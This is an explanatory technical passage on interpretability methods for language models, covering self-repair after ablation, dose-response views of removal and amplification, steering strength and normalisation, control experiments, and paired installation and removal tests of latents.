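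Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often increased its contribution to the answer. In the middle layers, this compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit.

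Some of the compensation that McGrath and colleagues saw came from reduced suppression rather than from anything new. Late MLP layers normally lowered the logit of the model's top answer, and after the removal they lowered it less. The deeper the removed layer, the more of the compensation came from this source. At layer 23 of 32, where the size of the loss best predicted the size of the compensation, nearly all of it did.

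Rushing and Nanda then measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text. Their definition is

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 logits to the right answer, but removing it lowers that answer's logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. Across a million tokens, many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, and other models gave similar results. But self-repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. The model could compensate almost fully for the loss of a head on one token and not at all for the same head on another. Sometimes it overcompensated and did better without the head.

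One of their examples shows how this can happen without any component taking over. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Removing the early component also removes that response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, even though the early component was adding x.

Because of self-repair, a researcher who removes one component at a time can miss both the main component and its backups, as with the OR gates described earlier. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) addresses this by removing the main heads first and measuring how much each remaining head's importance grows. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by single removals put a documented backup above another head only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking them by growth in importance raised this to 94%.

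A growing effect still doesn't show why it grows. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model with output y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u and f is a later component. In one version, f = −x, so f always cancels x and y is 0 whether or not x is removed. In the other, f is 0 while x is present and becomes u when x is removed, so y stays at u. Removing x therefore has no effect on y in either version, even though f always opposes x in the first and acts only after x is removed in the second.

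### Removal as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, by Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, argues that much of what researchers have called self-repair is constant opposition. A single removal can't test this because it gives only one data point besides the unedited run. The team therefore changed the signal by varying amounts. They used the true/false task described earlier, in which one or two neurons (the core) carry about half of the verdict.

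Every prompt in the study has a partner that differs only in the fact asserted, so that one is true and the other false. Let m be the midpoint between the core neuron's activations on the two prompts, and let Δ be its activation on the partner minus its activation on the prompt itself. Setting the neuron to any value v then corresponds to

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

As before, +1 is the unedited value, 0 is the midpoint (no signal) and −1 is the partner's value (an inverted signal).

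Every ordinary removal method corresponds to a point on this scale, but the researcher doesn't choose which point. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart, so the midpoint is 4. Each method's position then follows from the formula.

| Edit | λ on the true statement | λ on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Set to the midpoint, 4 | 0 | 0 |
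| Swap in the partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| Set to 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Set to a dataset mean of 5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Resample, with a donor at 6 | +1 | −1 |
| Double | +4 | 0 |

Zeroing the neuron doesn't remove the signal on either statement. Both end up with a signal for "false" twice as strong as the false statement normally produces, so zeroing reverses the signal on the true statement and amplifies it on the false one. Doubling the neuron removes the signal on the false statement, because it moves the neuron from 2 to the midpoint. The multiplier α scales a component's whole output, including the part that both prompts share, whereas λ scales only the part that differs. The two are equivalent only when the midpoint is 0, and the core neurons' midpoints often weren't 0.

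Mean ablation gives an average dose of 0 if the reference set contains equal numbers of true and false statements, but the dose for an individual pair can be far from 0. The formula divides by the gap between the two activations, so a pair with a small gap gets an extreme dose. The largest in the study had a magnitude of 5.1. Resampling from a balanced set changes almost nothing about half the time, when the donor is of the same kind, and inverts the signal the rest of the time, when the donor is of the opposite kind. Some of the unevenness that earlier studies found in self-repair may therefore have come from doses that varied from prompt to prompt.

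### Counterweights and relays

To measure how a later component responds, the researchers set the core to a chosen λ and let the model run. In that altered run, they then replaced the later component's activation with its value on the partner prompt, with the core shifted by the same amount in the opposite direction there. The resulting fall in the verdict's margin is the later component's contribution, E. Both margins come from the altered run, so the core's direct effect cancels out. The contributions approximately followed

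E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core provides no signal, and γ is how much its contribution changes per unit of the core's signal. In the paper's terms, a component with positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on, and one with negative γ is a counterweight, which works against it. Removing the core raises a counterweight's contribution by the size of γ, which looks like compensation even though the component still follows the same rule.

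One of the strongest counterweights was a neuron in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B, with own at about −1.8 and γ at about −1.2. On true statements, it lowered the margin by 2.86 logits in the unedited model and by 0.50 when the core was inverted. When the researchers pushed the core further, to λ = −3, −5 and −7, the neuron supported the verdict by 2.93, 3.95 and 4.08. Its response was still growing at λ = −3 but had nearly levelled off by −7.

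Of the 81 later components tested in the four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The ratio may not hold for components chosen differently, because the researchers picked ones whose output promotes or suppresses words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake". At the two settings not used to fit the lines, the straight lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Slightly curved lines explained more, so a straight line is a good approximation but not exact.

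The researchers repeated the experiment on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. They varied the signal from two of the three main name-copying heads, L9H6 and L9H9, and measured ten heads in the next two layers. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights. L10H7 was the strongest, with a slope of −0.886, seven times the size of the next largest. Earlier work had found that this head suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict, so it pushes less against "Mary" once the heads that promote "Mary" are removed.

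Five of the seven were backup name movers, which Wang and colleagues had described as taking over only after a knockout. Their contributions instead rose gradually as the signal fell, though the slopes were small, between −0.018 and −0.127. Two other backups had slopes too close to zero to distinguish from no response. One suppressing head, L11H10, had a curved response, which became straight once the researchers also controlled L10H7, the head it had been responding to.

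The GPT-2 result makes the law more credible because other researchers had chosen the task and the heads. But it covers only ten heads, and the main evidence comes from one true/false task, measured at a single token. The paper also does not rule out backups that are unconnected to the core in the unedited model and start working only after the core is removed.

### Standing and switched-on compensation

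The two kinds of compensation lead to different predictions about amplification. Suppose the core writes 4λ to the margin in two cases. In one, a standing counterweight writes 1 − 2λ. In the other, a backup does nothing at normal strength but replaces 70% of the loss when the core's signal is gone. Doubling here means doubling the signal, from λ = 1 to λ = 2.

| Core's signal | Core writes | Counterweight writes | Total with counterweight | Backup writes | Total with backup |
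|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed, λ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Normal, λ = 1 | 4 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Doubled, λ = 2 | 8 | −3 | 5 | 0 | 8 |

With the counterweight, removal lowers the total by 2 and doubling raises it by 2. The experiments are mirror images, and both understate the core's own contribution of 4 by half. With the backup, removal lowers the total by only 1.2 while doubling raises it by the full 4. Here removal understates the core and amplification doesn't. A researcher who found a small removal effect and a large doubling effect would therefore have some reason to suspect a switched-on backup, but none to suspect a standing counterweight that follows a straight line. (Relays make both effects larger. If a relay wrote 2λ and there were no counterweight, removal and doubling would each change the total by 6.)

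The figures for doubling with the counterweight are extrapolated, because the doses in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* ranged only from +1 down to −7. If the counterweight in the table levelled off at −2 above normal strength, doubling would bring the total to 6 instead of 5. The doubling effect would then be 3, compared with a removal effect of 2, so an entirely standing mechanism would produce a moderate version of the pattern expected from a backup.

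Rushing and Nanda came closer to testing amplification. They multiplied the output of L21H1, a head in GPT-2 medium, by three and added it to the stream that the same head reads. The head's direct effect on the right answer fell in proportion to how much they added. This shows that opposition can increase when a signal rises above its normal level, though some other heads strengthened their effect instead. But the experiment tested how a head responds to its own output, not how later components respond to it.

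It is still unclear whether backups that switch on after a removal are common. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removes retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the prompt, and splits the repair that follows into three parts: reduced suppression from heads known to suppress the answer, changes in all other heads and MLP layers, and normalisation. With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, the other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. With twenty or more removed, they supplied at least twice as much as the suppressing heads. The paper calls their contribution the backup response, and some of it may well come from components that switch on. But the figure is a net change, so it would also rise if a component that suppresses the answer, but isn't on the list of suppressing heads, became weaker.

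Measuring what a suspected backup contributes in the unedited model helps show whether it is a backup or a counterweight, but is not conclusive. A component that clearly lowers the right answer's score before the removal and lowers it less afterwards fits the description of a counterweight. A component that contributes nothing beforehand could be either. For example, a counterweight that writes 2 − 2λ contributes 0 at normal strength (λ = 1) and 2 after removal (λ = 0), as a dormant backup could. Weakening the core in steps can distinguish them. At λ = 0.5, this counterweight already contributes 1, while a backup that switches on only below 0.3 still contributes nothing.

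A researcher can measure how much the core itself writes by removing it while holding all later components at their unedited values. The total then falls by 4 in both examples. The ordinary removal effect instead measures how much worse the model does without the core when the rest of the model can adjust.

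## How to amplify a component and notice when the model breaks

Removal is complete once the component's contribution is gone, but amplification has no natural stopping point. A large enough edit to almost any part of a model will change its output, so it is hard to find strengths at which the output changes because of what the component does rather than because the model has stopped working.

### The natural range and the choice of edit

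The first step is to run the unedited model on a few hundred prompts, some that produce the behaviour and some that don't, and save the component's activation at the tokens where the edit will go. The statistics to keep are the median, the maximum, a high percentile such as the 99th, and the share of tokens on which the component is inactive. For a direction, they should also include the typical length of the residual stream at that layer.

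The maximum used for clamping a latent should exclude the first token. In many models, this token is a special marker at the start of every text. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found latents in Llama 3.1 8B that respond to the marker far more strongly than to ordinary words. One latent, whose automatic label mentions money and finance, reached 156 on the marker, so clamping it at its maximum over all tokens would set it to a value that no word produces.

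The right edit depends on the claim being tested. Multiplying, the usual choice for heads and neurons, tests whether increasing the component's existing activity gives more of the behaviour, so it needs prompts on which the component is active. Adding leaves tokens that started at different levels at different levels. Clamping makes the final value easier to compare with the natural range, but it lowers any activation that was already above the chosen value. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) combines adding and clamping: it adds a direction, then limits the stream's projection onto it, with an upper bound meant to keep the result within the natural range.

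Strengths from different papers can't be compared without checking their units, because a strength of 2 can mean very different things. At that strength, Templeton and colleagues set a latent to twice the highest activation they had recorded. Ronge and colleagues multiply the latent's current activation by the coefficient and add the result to the activation, so a coefficient of 2 triples it. They call this clamping, although their formula describes multiplication. At a strength of 2, *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) adds a vector twice as long as the typical residual stream.

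### Sweeping the strength

The strengths should grow by a roughly constant factor, because nobody knows in advance at what order of magnitude an effect will begin. Gangloff used 15 strengths, from 0.005 to 2, and both added and subtracted the vector at each. Prompts and random seeds should stay the same throughout, so that only the edit differs.

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) show in *Look Before You Steer* that testing a single strength can miss latents that work at other strengths. They selected latents associated with harmful requests, mostly in Google's Gemma-2 models, and added each latent's direction at coefficients from 0.25 to 20. For each latent, they recorded the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by 10 percentage points. In layer 20 of the 2-billion-parameter model, 23 of 100 latents reached that threshold at 2, another 39 at 3 and another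 25 at 5. Twelve never reached it. Testing only a coefficient of 2 would have missed 77 latents, most of which worked at 3 or 5.

The threshold also depends on the layer. In the 9-billion-parameter model, 2 of 75 latents failed to reach it at layer 20, compared with 46 of 100 at layer 36. At layer 24 of the smaller model, so much of the text collapsed that Khan and colleagues left the layer out of their main analysis. The stream's length there is about 188, compared with 75 two layers earlier, and they say this made each coefficient about 2.5 times as strong. That explanation works only if the experiment multiplied each coefficient by the stream's length, but the formula in the paper, h + αv, has no such factor. Reporting the length of the added vector would avoid this kind of confusion.

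Some of the variation between latents comes from their neighbours. If two latents' directions have a cosine similarity of c, adding α of one also adds about αc along the other. Khan and colleagues found that latents with many close neighbours usually needed smaller coefficients (a rank correlation of −0.546 at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model). The neighbours of easily steered latents also pointed 3.4 times more strongly towards refusal. So when amplifying one latent produces refusals, other latents may cause part of the effect. The correlation was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, and in Qwen3-8B it disappeared among the latents that responded at all.

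In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to clamp a latent outside its observed range to get interesting results. They suspected a similar cause, that several related latents tend to be active together on ordinary text, so one acting alone may need an unnatural value to have the same influence. They typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the recorded maximum. At 5 times the maximum, a latent for transport infrastructure made the model recommend walking to the grocery store across a bridge. Like the Golden Gate Bridge example, this showed that latents could steer a large commercial model, but it didn't show what they do at ordinary strength.

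A sweep over coefficients can also produce answers other than the intended one. Ronge and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 the prompt "My favorite sport is", which the unedited model completed with baseball. When they amplified a latent labelled as responding to tennis, the answer became soccer at a coefficient of 1 and tennis at 2. When they amplified a latent about coffee and health on a prompt about a favourite drink, the model answered coffee at 5 and hot tea at 6, and its grammar was starting to fail by 8. Amplifying a latent labelled as responding to pigeons changed the answer from a hummingbird to an American robin at 2, 5 and 10, and never produced a pigeon.

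These are single completions from a fixed seed, so they show what can happen rather than how often. But the soccer answer doesn't require anything strange inside the model. Suppose the latent raises the logits of several sports in strict proportion to its strength, as in this made-up example:

| Coefficient | Baseball | Soccer | Tennis | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4.5 | 2 | Baseball |
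| 1 | 5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | Soccer |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 | 7 | Tennis |

Tennis gains 2.5 logits at each step, more than any other sport, but it starts so far behind that soccer overtakes baseball first. A researcher who recorded only the answer would see it change from baseball to soccer and then to tennis, and would miss the steady effect on tennis that the logits show from the beginning.

### What to measure besides the behaviour

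At every strength, researchers should measure the target behaviour and check whether the text is fluent, whether it still addresses the prompt, and whether the model can still do tasks unrelated to the edit. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar test suite. A language model scores each response from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expresses the target concept, how relevant it is to the instruction and how fluent it is. Separate tests cover general knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and refusals.

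To choose a strength, they combine the three scores into a harmonic mean,

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency),

and set it to 0 if any score is 0. A response with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5. One that repeats the concept endlessly and ignores the question gets 0, however clearly it expresses the concept.

Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models. The table shows some of the results for the smaller model on English instructions, averaged over 50 concepts. Each adjustable method is at the strength that gave it the best overall score, and all figures are changes from the unedited model.

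| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Adding a difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Adding an autoencoder latent | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Adding learned directions at every layer, with a strength that varies by token | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Adding a difference between random groups | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

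The simple edits that interpretability researchers mostly use (second and third rows) reduced relevance about as much as they increased expression of the concept, and reduced fluency nearly as much. Side effects generally grew with the effect on the target. No steering method on either model expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage, averaged over eleven measures. The comparison with prompting matters most to developers who want to control a model. For someone testing what a component does, it matters more that a change in the target behaviour usually brings other changes with it.

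A strength that seems safe on one set of prompts may not be safe on another. When Yang and colleagues gave the same model instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the difference of averages still added 0.31 to the concept score, but the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58. Someone who measured the concept score on all the prompts but fluency only on the English ones would have missed the greater loss of fluency.

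Scoring can also become unreliable when amplification breaks the model. Khan and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". On a sample of 160 completions, this method agreed with an independent judge 78% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time at a coefficient of 10 and 50% at 20. At those coefficients the model often repeated itself, and the repeated text contained no refusal phrase. The measured refusal rate can therefore fall as the coefficient rises because the output has become repetitive, and on a graph this would look as if amplifying a refusal latent had reduced refusal.

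To guard against this, Khan and colleagues discarded completions that had fewer than five tokens, repeated a token more than 15 times in a row, or had a very low probability under the unedited model (an average log-probability below −5 per token). At layer 20, about 24% of the data failed the filter. Filtering is sensible, but the completions that pass may not be typical of what the model produces under a strong edit. A paper should report the share discarded at each strength, along with the effect measured on the rest.

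### How a large edit crowds out everything else

Large edits can break a model because of normalisation. Most current language models normalise the residual stream before every layer and before the final logits, dividing the vector by a number proportional to its length and scaling each entry by a learned weight. Each layer therefore receives a vector of about the same length, so if an edit makes one part of the stream much larger, every other part shrinks in the layer's input.

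Suppose the stream h has length 100 and a researcher adds a vector v of length 200 at right angles to it. (Right angles are a reasonable assumption for unrelated directions. In the models that Gangloff studied, their cosine similarity is typically about 0.015 in size.) By Pythagoras, the new length is

|h + v| = √(100² + 200²) ≈ 224.

Normalisation used to divide the original content by 100, and now divides it by 224. The next layer therefore reads that content at 100/224, or 45%, of its former size. Nothing has erased the prompt from the stream, but every signal about it is less than half as strong. In general, if v is k times as long as h,

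original content = 1/√(1 + k²) of its former size,

added vector = k/√(1 + k²) of what the layer reads, as a share of its total length.

| k | Original content | Added vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% | 45% |
| 1 | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 45% | 89% |
| 5 | 20% | 98% |
| 10 | 10% | 99.5% |

(The two percentages don't add up to 100 because the parts are at right angles, so it is their squares that add up.)

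As k grows, the original content's share of the next layer's input shrinks towards 0% and the added vector's share rises towards 100%. In the limit, the next layer receives the same vector at every edited token, whatever the prompt, so it can't respond to the question. This fits what Templeton and colleagues saw at around a hundred times a latent's maximum, where the model could repeat one token indefinitely. The dose curve must also eventually flatten. Going from k = 10 to k = 20 doubles the edit but barely changes the next layer's input, so a plateau at high strength reveals little about the component.

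There may be a useful range below that limit. In the theoretical model of *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), the probabilities of words unrelated to the target start to fall while those of target words are still rising. This helps keep the text on target, at least until the words that a sentence needs also become less likely.

Shrinking the edited stream back to its original length, as *A Coin Flip Per Token* does, doesn't change what the next layer receives, because that layer divides by the length anyway. It does change how much later layers contribute. In the example, rescaling cuts the original content in the stream from 100 to 45, and later layers then add outputs of ordinary size to this shorter stream, so their outputs make up a larger share of it. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) finds that at high strengths, restoring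 the length can produce less natural text and a greater loss of general knowledge than leaving the length unchanged.

Normalisation can also weaken the added vector. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors trained to improve the mathematical reasoning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked less well at layers 23 and 24 than at neighbouring layers. Inserting a vector just after the normalisation step at the start of layer 25 recovered most of the lost performance. A weak effect may therefore reflect where the researcher added the vector more than what its direction represents in the model.

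### From no effect to nonsense

Gangloff's experiment covers a full sweep of strengths, where strength means the same as k in the table above. The models were the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen versions of DeepSeek-R1. Gangloff computed a vector for each mathematical concept by taking the average activation over texts about that concept and subtracting the average over all concepts. The main test used twelve pairs in which one concept includes the other, as monoids include groups. While a model wrote about the narrower concept, Gangloff added or subtracted the broader concept's vector.

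Two of the measurements need explaining. The readout shows how far the finished text points towards the broader concept when the unedited model reads it again. The cost is how much less likely the unedited model finds each token than it finds the tokens of its own text, on a logarithmic scale. A cost of 0.2 means that tokens are 18% less likely on average, and Gangloff counted text as degraded from that point on. These are the results for the larger model, with the share of original content calculated from the formula:

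| Strength | Original content | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 0.1 | 99% or more | The readout didn't move |
| 0.15 to 0.55 | 99% to 88% | The readout rose with adding and fell with subtracting; the cost reached about 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 76% | The cost reached 0.74 to 0.89, so tokens were less than half as likely |
| 1.3 and above | 61% or less | The text was incoherent and the readout stopped following the edit |

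In the smaller model the usable window was narrower, starting at 0.24 for subtracting and 0.36 for adding. Shrinkage is probably not the only cause of the collapse, since at 0.85 the next layer still receives three quarters of the original content. Later layers also respond to the added vector, a strong signal that would never normally be present at every token.

At high strengths, the readout misleadingly suggests that the vector's effect has reversed. From 1.3 upwards, subtracting the broader concept raised its readout by 28 to 209 standard deviations. At 2, adding the concept pushed its readout below the unedited level in both models. But at −1.3, the readouts of other concepts rose as well, and the one Gangloff had subtracted ranked only between 62nd and 68th of 136. The text consisted of stray punctuation after subtracting and repeated connectives after adding.

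Even inside the window, the readout overstated the effect. Gangloff had another language model judge which of two texts was more about the concept, and calibrated the judge by inserting real sentences into unedited answers to questions such as how many seconds are in a week. Inserting one sentence about the concept that didn't name it raised the readout by 0.15 standard deviations, and the judge detected the change. Steering raised the readout more, by 0.21, but the judge detected practically no difference. The readout uses the same vector as the edit, so it partly measures the edit itself.

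Steering had a small but real effect on texts that were already about a related concept. In the smaller model, the broader concept's name appeared 0.51 times per 100 words without steering, 0.73 times after adding at 0.55, and 0.33 times after subtracting. Clamping the stream at 1 to 1.5 times the concept's natural level didn't amplify the concept, and from 2 times the text got worse.

### Telling an effect from damage

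A dose curve is most convincing at low strengths. If the behaviour starts to change while fluency, relevance and unrelated skills are still close to their unedited levels, and keeps changing in the same direction over several strengths, damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. Damage should be the first suspect when the behaviour changes only after fluency has dropped. The researcher should decide how much loss of fluency is acceptable before looking at the behaviour, to avoid the temptation to set the limit to include the most interesting result.

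The curve needs a matched control that applies the same edit at the same layer and tokens, but with a random direction of the same length. In Gangloff's smaller model, subtracting the broader concept's vector at 0.36 lowered the judge's score for that concept by 0.18, but random directions lowered it by 0.11, so more than half of the drop may have had nothing to do with the concept. The random groups in Yang and colleagues' comparison did almost no harm, but the difference between two random groups can be a much shorter vector than the difference between two real ones, so this kind of control should be scaled to the same length.

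Random directions can also be too weak a control. Gangloff made other vectors by subtracting only a single set of general mathematical texts. At 1.3, these turned 94% of the words into connectives such as "So" and "Therefore", which random directions never did. The effect was therefore specific by the usual standard, but not specific to any one concept. Vectors made this way are similar to each other (their average cosine similarity is roughly 0.7 to 0.8), and the part they share pushes the model towards the style of a mathematical derivation. Comparing one concept's vector with another's would have revealed this, so both kinds of control are worth running.

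The sign of the edit provides another test. If a direction carries a signal that the model uses, adding and subtracting it should push the behaviour in opposite ways, whereas damage tends to push it the same way. Let g(s) be the change in the behaviour at strength s. Then

signed part = [g(s) − g(−s)] / 2,

shared part = [g(s) + g(−s)] / 2.

Suppose a model refuses 60% of a set of prompts. It refuses 40% after the researcher adds a supposed refusal direction, and 30% after the researcher subtracts the same amount. The changes are −20 and −30 points. Their average, −25, is the effect shared by both edits, and half their difference, +5, is the effect that depends on the sign. Most of the fall therefore happens whether the direction is added or subtracted, and the signed part slightly raises refusal when the direction is added. With only the first result, the researcher might have attributed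 the fall to amplifying the direction.

Yang and colleagues used the same logic on an unexpected improvement. Some weak edits raised the smaller model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, although the edited concepts were supposed to be unrelated to it. When they reversed the directions, some of the gains disappeared or became losses, so those gains depended on the direction and couldn't be explained by any small disturbance helping a little. In an earlier example, Templeton and colleagues clamped a latent for errors in code at three times its maximum, and the model reported an error in correct code. When they clamped it at minus five times its maximum, the model predicted the output of faulty code as if the fault weren't there.

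A large shared part doesn't always mean damage. It can also come from a ceiling effect if the model already refuses nearly every prompt, and measuring logits avoids this. Adding and subtracting may also be unequal tests, because an autoencoder latent is never negative on ordinary text. Subtracting any amount from an inactive latent therefore takes it outside its normal range, while adding a little may not. Finally, some components work best at a particular level, like the matching circuit described earlier. Small edits of either sign should weaken such a component without harming fluency or unrelated skills, and edits of the same size in random directions should have much less effect.

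## How to test a component at values the model itself produces

When an amplification experiment passes every check, the text stays fluent, random directions have little effect, and adding and subtracting the component push the behaviour in opposite directions. This shows that later layers respond to the component at the strengths tested. The component may still not produce the behaviour in an unedited run, where its values may be much smaller, or may hardly differ between prompts that elicit the behaviour and prompts that don't. To test whether it does, researchers have to give the component values that it takes on ordinary prompts.

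### Four claims about one latent

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, separate four claims that people often run together:

- Association: the component's value differs between prompts that show the behaviour and prompts that don't.
- Control: editing the component changes the behaviour.
- Sufficiency: the component's natural value, copied from a prompt that shows the behaviour, produces the behaviour in a prompt that doesn't.
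- Use: the model's own computation of the behaviour depends on the component.

Their main test case is a pair of sparse-autoencoder latents that Ferrando and colleagues had found earlier in Gemma 2 2B. One is more active on the names of films, songs, cities and basketball players that are familiar to the model, and the other, the unknown-entity latent, is more active on unfamiliar names. When Ferrando and colleagues amplified the unknown-entity latent, the model declined to answer almost every question about an unfamiliar entity. This suggested that the latent is the model's own signal that an entity is unfamiliar.

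Che and Li first confirmed that the unknown-entity latent is associated with unknown entities and that steering it makes the model abstain more often. On 800 held-out entities, the latent was higher for a random unknown entity than for a random known one about 75% of the time. They then asked the model 400 questions about unknown entities, such as who directed a certain film, and counted it as abstaining when it said it didn't know, couldn't answer, or had never heard of the entity. The model abstained on 33.0% of the questions without steering and 79.0% with the published steering.

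That edit pushed the latent to about 118, while on unedited prompts its median was 4.8 and its highest value was 31.7. At every token from the entity's name to the end of the prompt, the edit added a vector about twice as long as the residual stream, which can affect behaviour just by crowding out other signals.

So Che and Li ran a narrower test on 400 new questions. They edited only the last token of the entity's name and set the latent either to a high but natural value (near the 95th percentile) or to the value that the published steering reaches.

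| Latent at the entity's last token | Abstention | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8) | 37.0% | |
| Set to 15.5, within the natural range | 38.5% | +1.5 points |
| Set to 117.8, beyond the natural range | 49.0% | +12.0 points |

The 95% interval for the natural value runs from −1.2 to 4.2 points, so any effect is small. The choice of 15.5 was also generous, because in a later set of matched questions the latent's average differed by only 4.6 between unknown and known entities, less than half the difference between 4.8 and 15.5.

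The published steering raised abstention by 46 points, while the intervention in the table's last row raised it by 12, even though both set the latent to the same value on the entity's last token. The two sets of questions were different samples from the same pool, so most of the gap probably comes from the other tokens that the published steering edited.

The known-entity latent failed a similar test. The question "What genre is Battlefield Play4Free?" can also use the game's abbreviation, BFP4F. Across 500 such pairs, the model was 11.2 points more accurate with the common name than with the rare one, and the latent's value was also higher. If the latent were responsible for the difference in accuracy, copying its value from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt should have raised accuracy by a similar amount. Copying the whole residual stream at that token raised accuracy by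 10.6 points, but copying only the latent's value changed it by −0.2 points.

Che and Li used a refusal direction as a positive control. Setting it to a natural value did change behaviour, so experiments of this kind can detect behavioural effects.

### Exchanging values between matched prompts

Setting a latent to its 95th percentile tests one value, chosen by the researcher. A paired test uses the values the component took on two matched prompts, a target that produces the behaviour and a comparison that doesn't. In the entity task, the target could be a question about an unknown film, and the comparison the same kind of question about a known film.

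Let Z₁ be the component's value on the target and Z₀ its value on the comparison. Let Y(prompt, value) be the behaviour when the researcher runs that prompt with the component set to that value. Averaged over all pairs,

natural contrast = Y(target, Z₁) − Y(comparison, Z₀).

Paired installation copies Z₁ into the comparison prompt, and paired removal copies Z₀ into the target prompt:

installation fraction = [Y(comparison, Z₁) − Y(comparison, Z₀)] / natural contrast,

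removal fraction = [Y(target, Z₁) − Y(target, Z₀)] / natural contrast.

These tests are the denoising and noising experiments described earlier, with the measured effects divided by the natural contrast. The division matters because an effect can be reliably above zero and still account for only a twentieth of the behaviour. Dividing by a contrast close to zero would make the results meaningless, so Che and Li ran the tests only where the contrast's 95% interval excluded zero.

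Downstream rescue approaches the same component from further back. The researcher edits the target run at an earlier point, in a way that changes both the component and the behaviour. Then, with that edit still in place, the researcher restores the component to its natural value:

rescue fraction = [Y(edited and restored) − Y(edited)] / [Y(normal) − Y(edited)].

If the earlier edit affected the behaviour entirely through the component, the fraction is 1. If it acted by other routes, restoring the component recovers little of the behaviour.

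Che and Li measure sufficiency by the installation fraction, and they measure use by the larger of the removal and rescue fractions. They take the larger because either test can miss a component the model uses. Removal, like noising, can miss one that has a substitute, and rescue, like denoising, can miss one that needs another component to work.

### When installation and removal disagree

A weak result for a latent might only mean that the autoencoder split the concept badly. Che and Li therefore also built ordinary directions, by subtracting the average stream on known entities from the average on unknown ones. They did this for Gemma and for Llama 3.1 8B, at layer 15 and the entity's last token. These are the abstention rates for the four combinations in Llama, over 400 pairs:

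| Prompt asks about | Direction's value comes from | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| A known entity | A known entity (unedited) | 30.0% |
| A known entity | An unknown entity (installation) | 70.0% |
| An unknown entity | A known entity (removal) | 71.75% |
| An unknown entity | An unknown entity (unedited) | 74.75% |

The natural contrast is 74.75 − 30.0 = 44.75 points. Installation covers 40.0 of those points, a fraction of 0.89, while removal covers only 3.0, or 0.07. Giving a known entity an unknown entity's value on this one direction therefore makes the model abstain nearly as often as it does for a truly unknown entity. The reverse swap, giving an unknown entity a known entity's value, barely reduces abstention.

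Gemma showed the opposite. Its natural contrast was 27.7 points over 148 pairs. Installation covered 7.4 of those points (0.27), and removal covered 16.9 (0.61). Much of Gemma's abstention depends on the direction's value, but that value alone isn't enough to produce it.

The interaction formula from the section on predictions is the removal effect minus the installation effect. It gives −37.0 points for Llama and +9.5 for Gemma. A negative value is predicted for an OR circuit and a positive value for an AND circuit. In Llama, some other signal of unfamiliarity probably keeps abstention high after the direction is removed, though self-repair could produce the same pattern.

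The full results, as fractions, are:

| Component | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement latents, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Familiarity direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Familiarity direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not run |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not run |

None of the four effects for the two latents was distinguishable from zero. But estimates from 148 pairs are imprecise, and the interval for installing the unknown-entity latent reaches 0.34. The results rule out the idea that this latent carries most of the difference in abstention, but it could still contribute modestly.

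The first row, where all the tests agree, concerns grammatical number. The model should prefer "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". An earlier team had labelled latents in Pythia-70M that help with this, and Che and Li treated 147 of them as one component. On 232 pairs built from new nouns, the preference for the singular verb differed by 7.32 logits between singular and plural prompts. Installing the latents' values reproduced 95% of that difference, removing them eliminated 95%, and rescue recovered 88% of what an earlier edit had taken away. Random sets of 147 latents, active about as often, moved the preference by only 0.28 to 0.65 logits.

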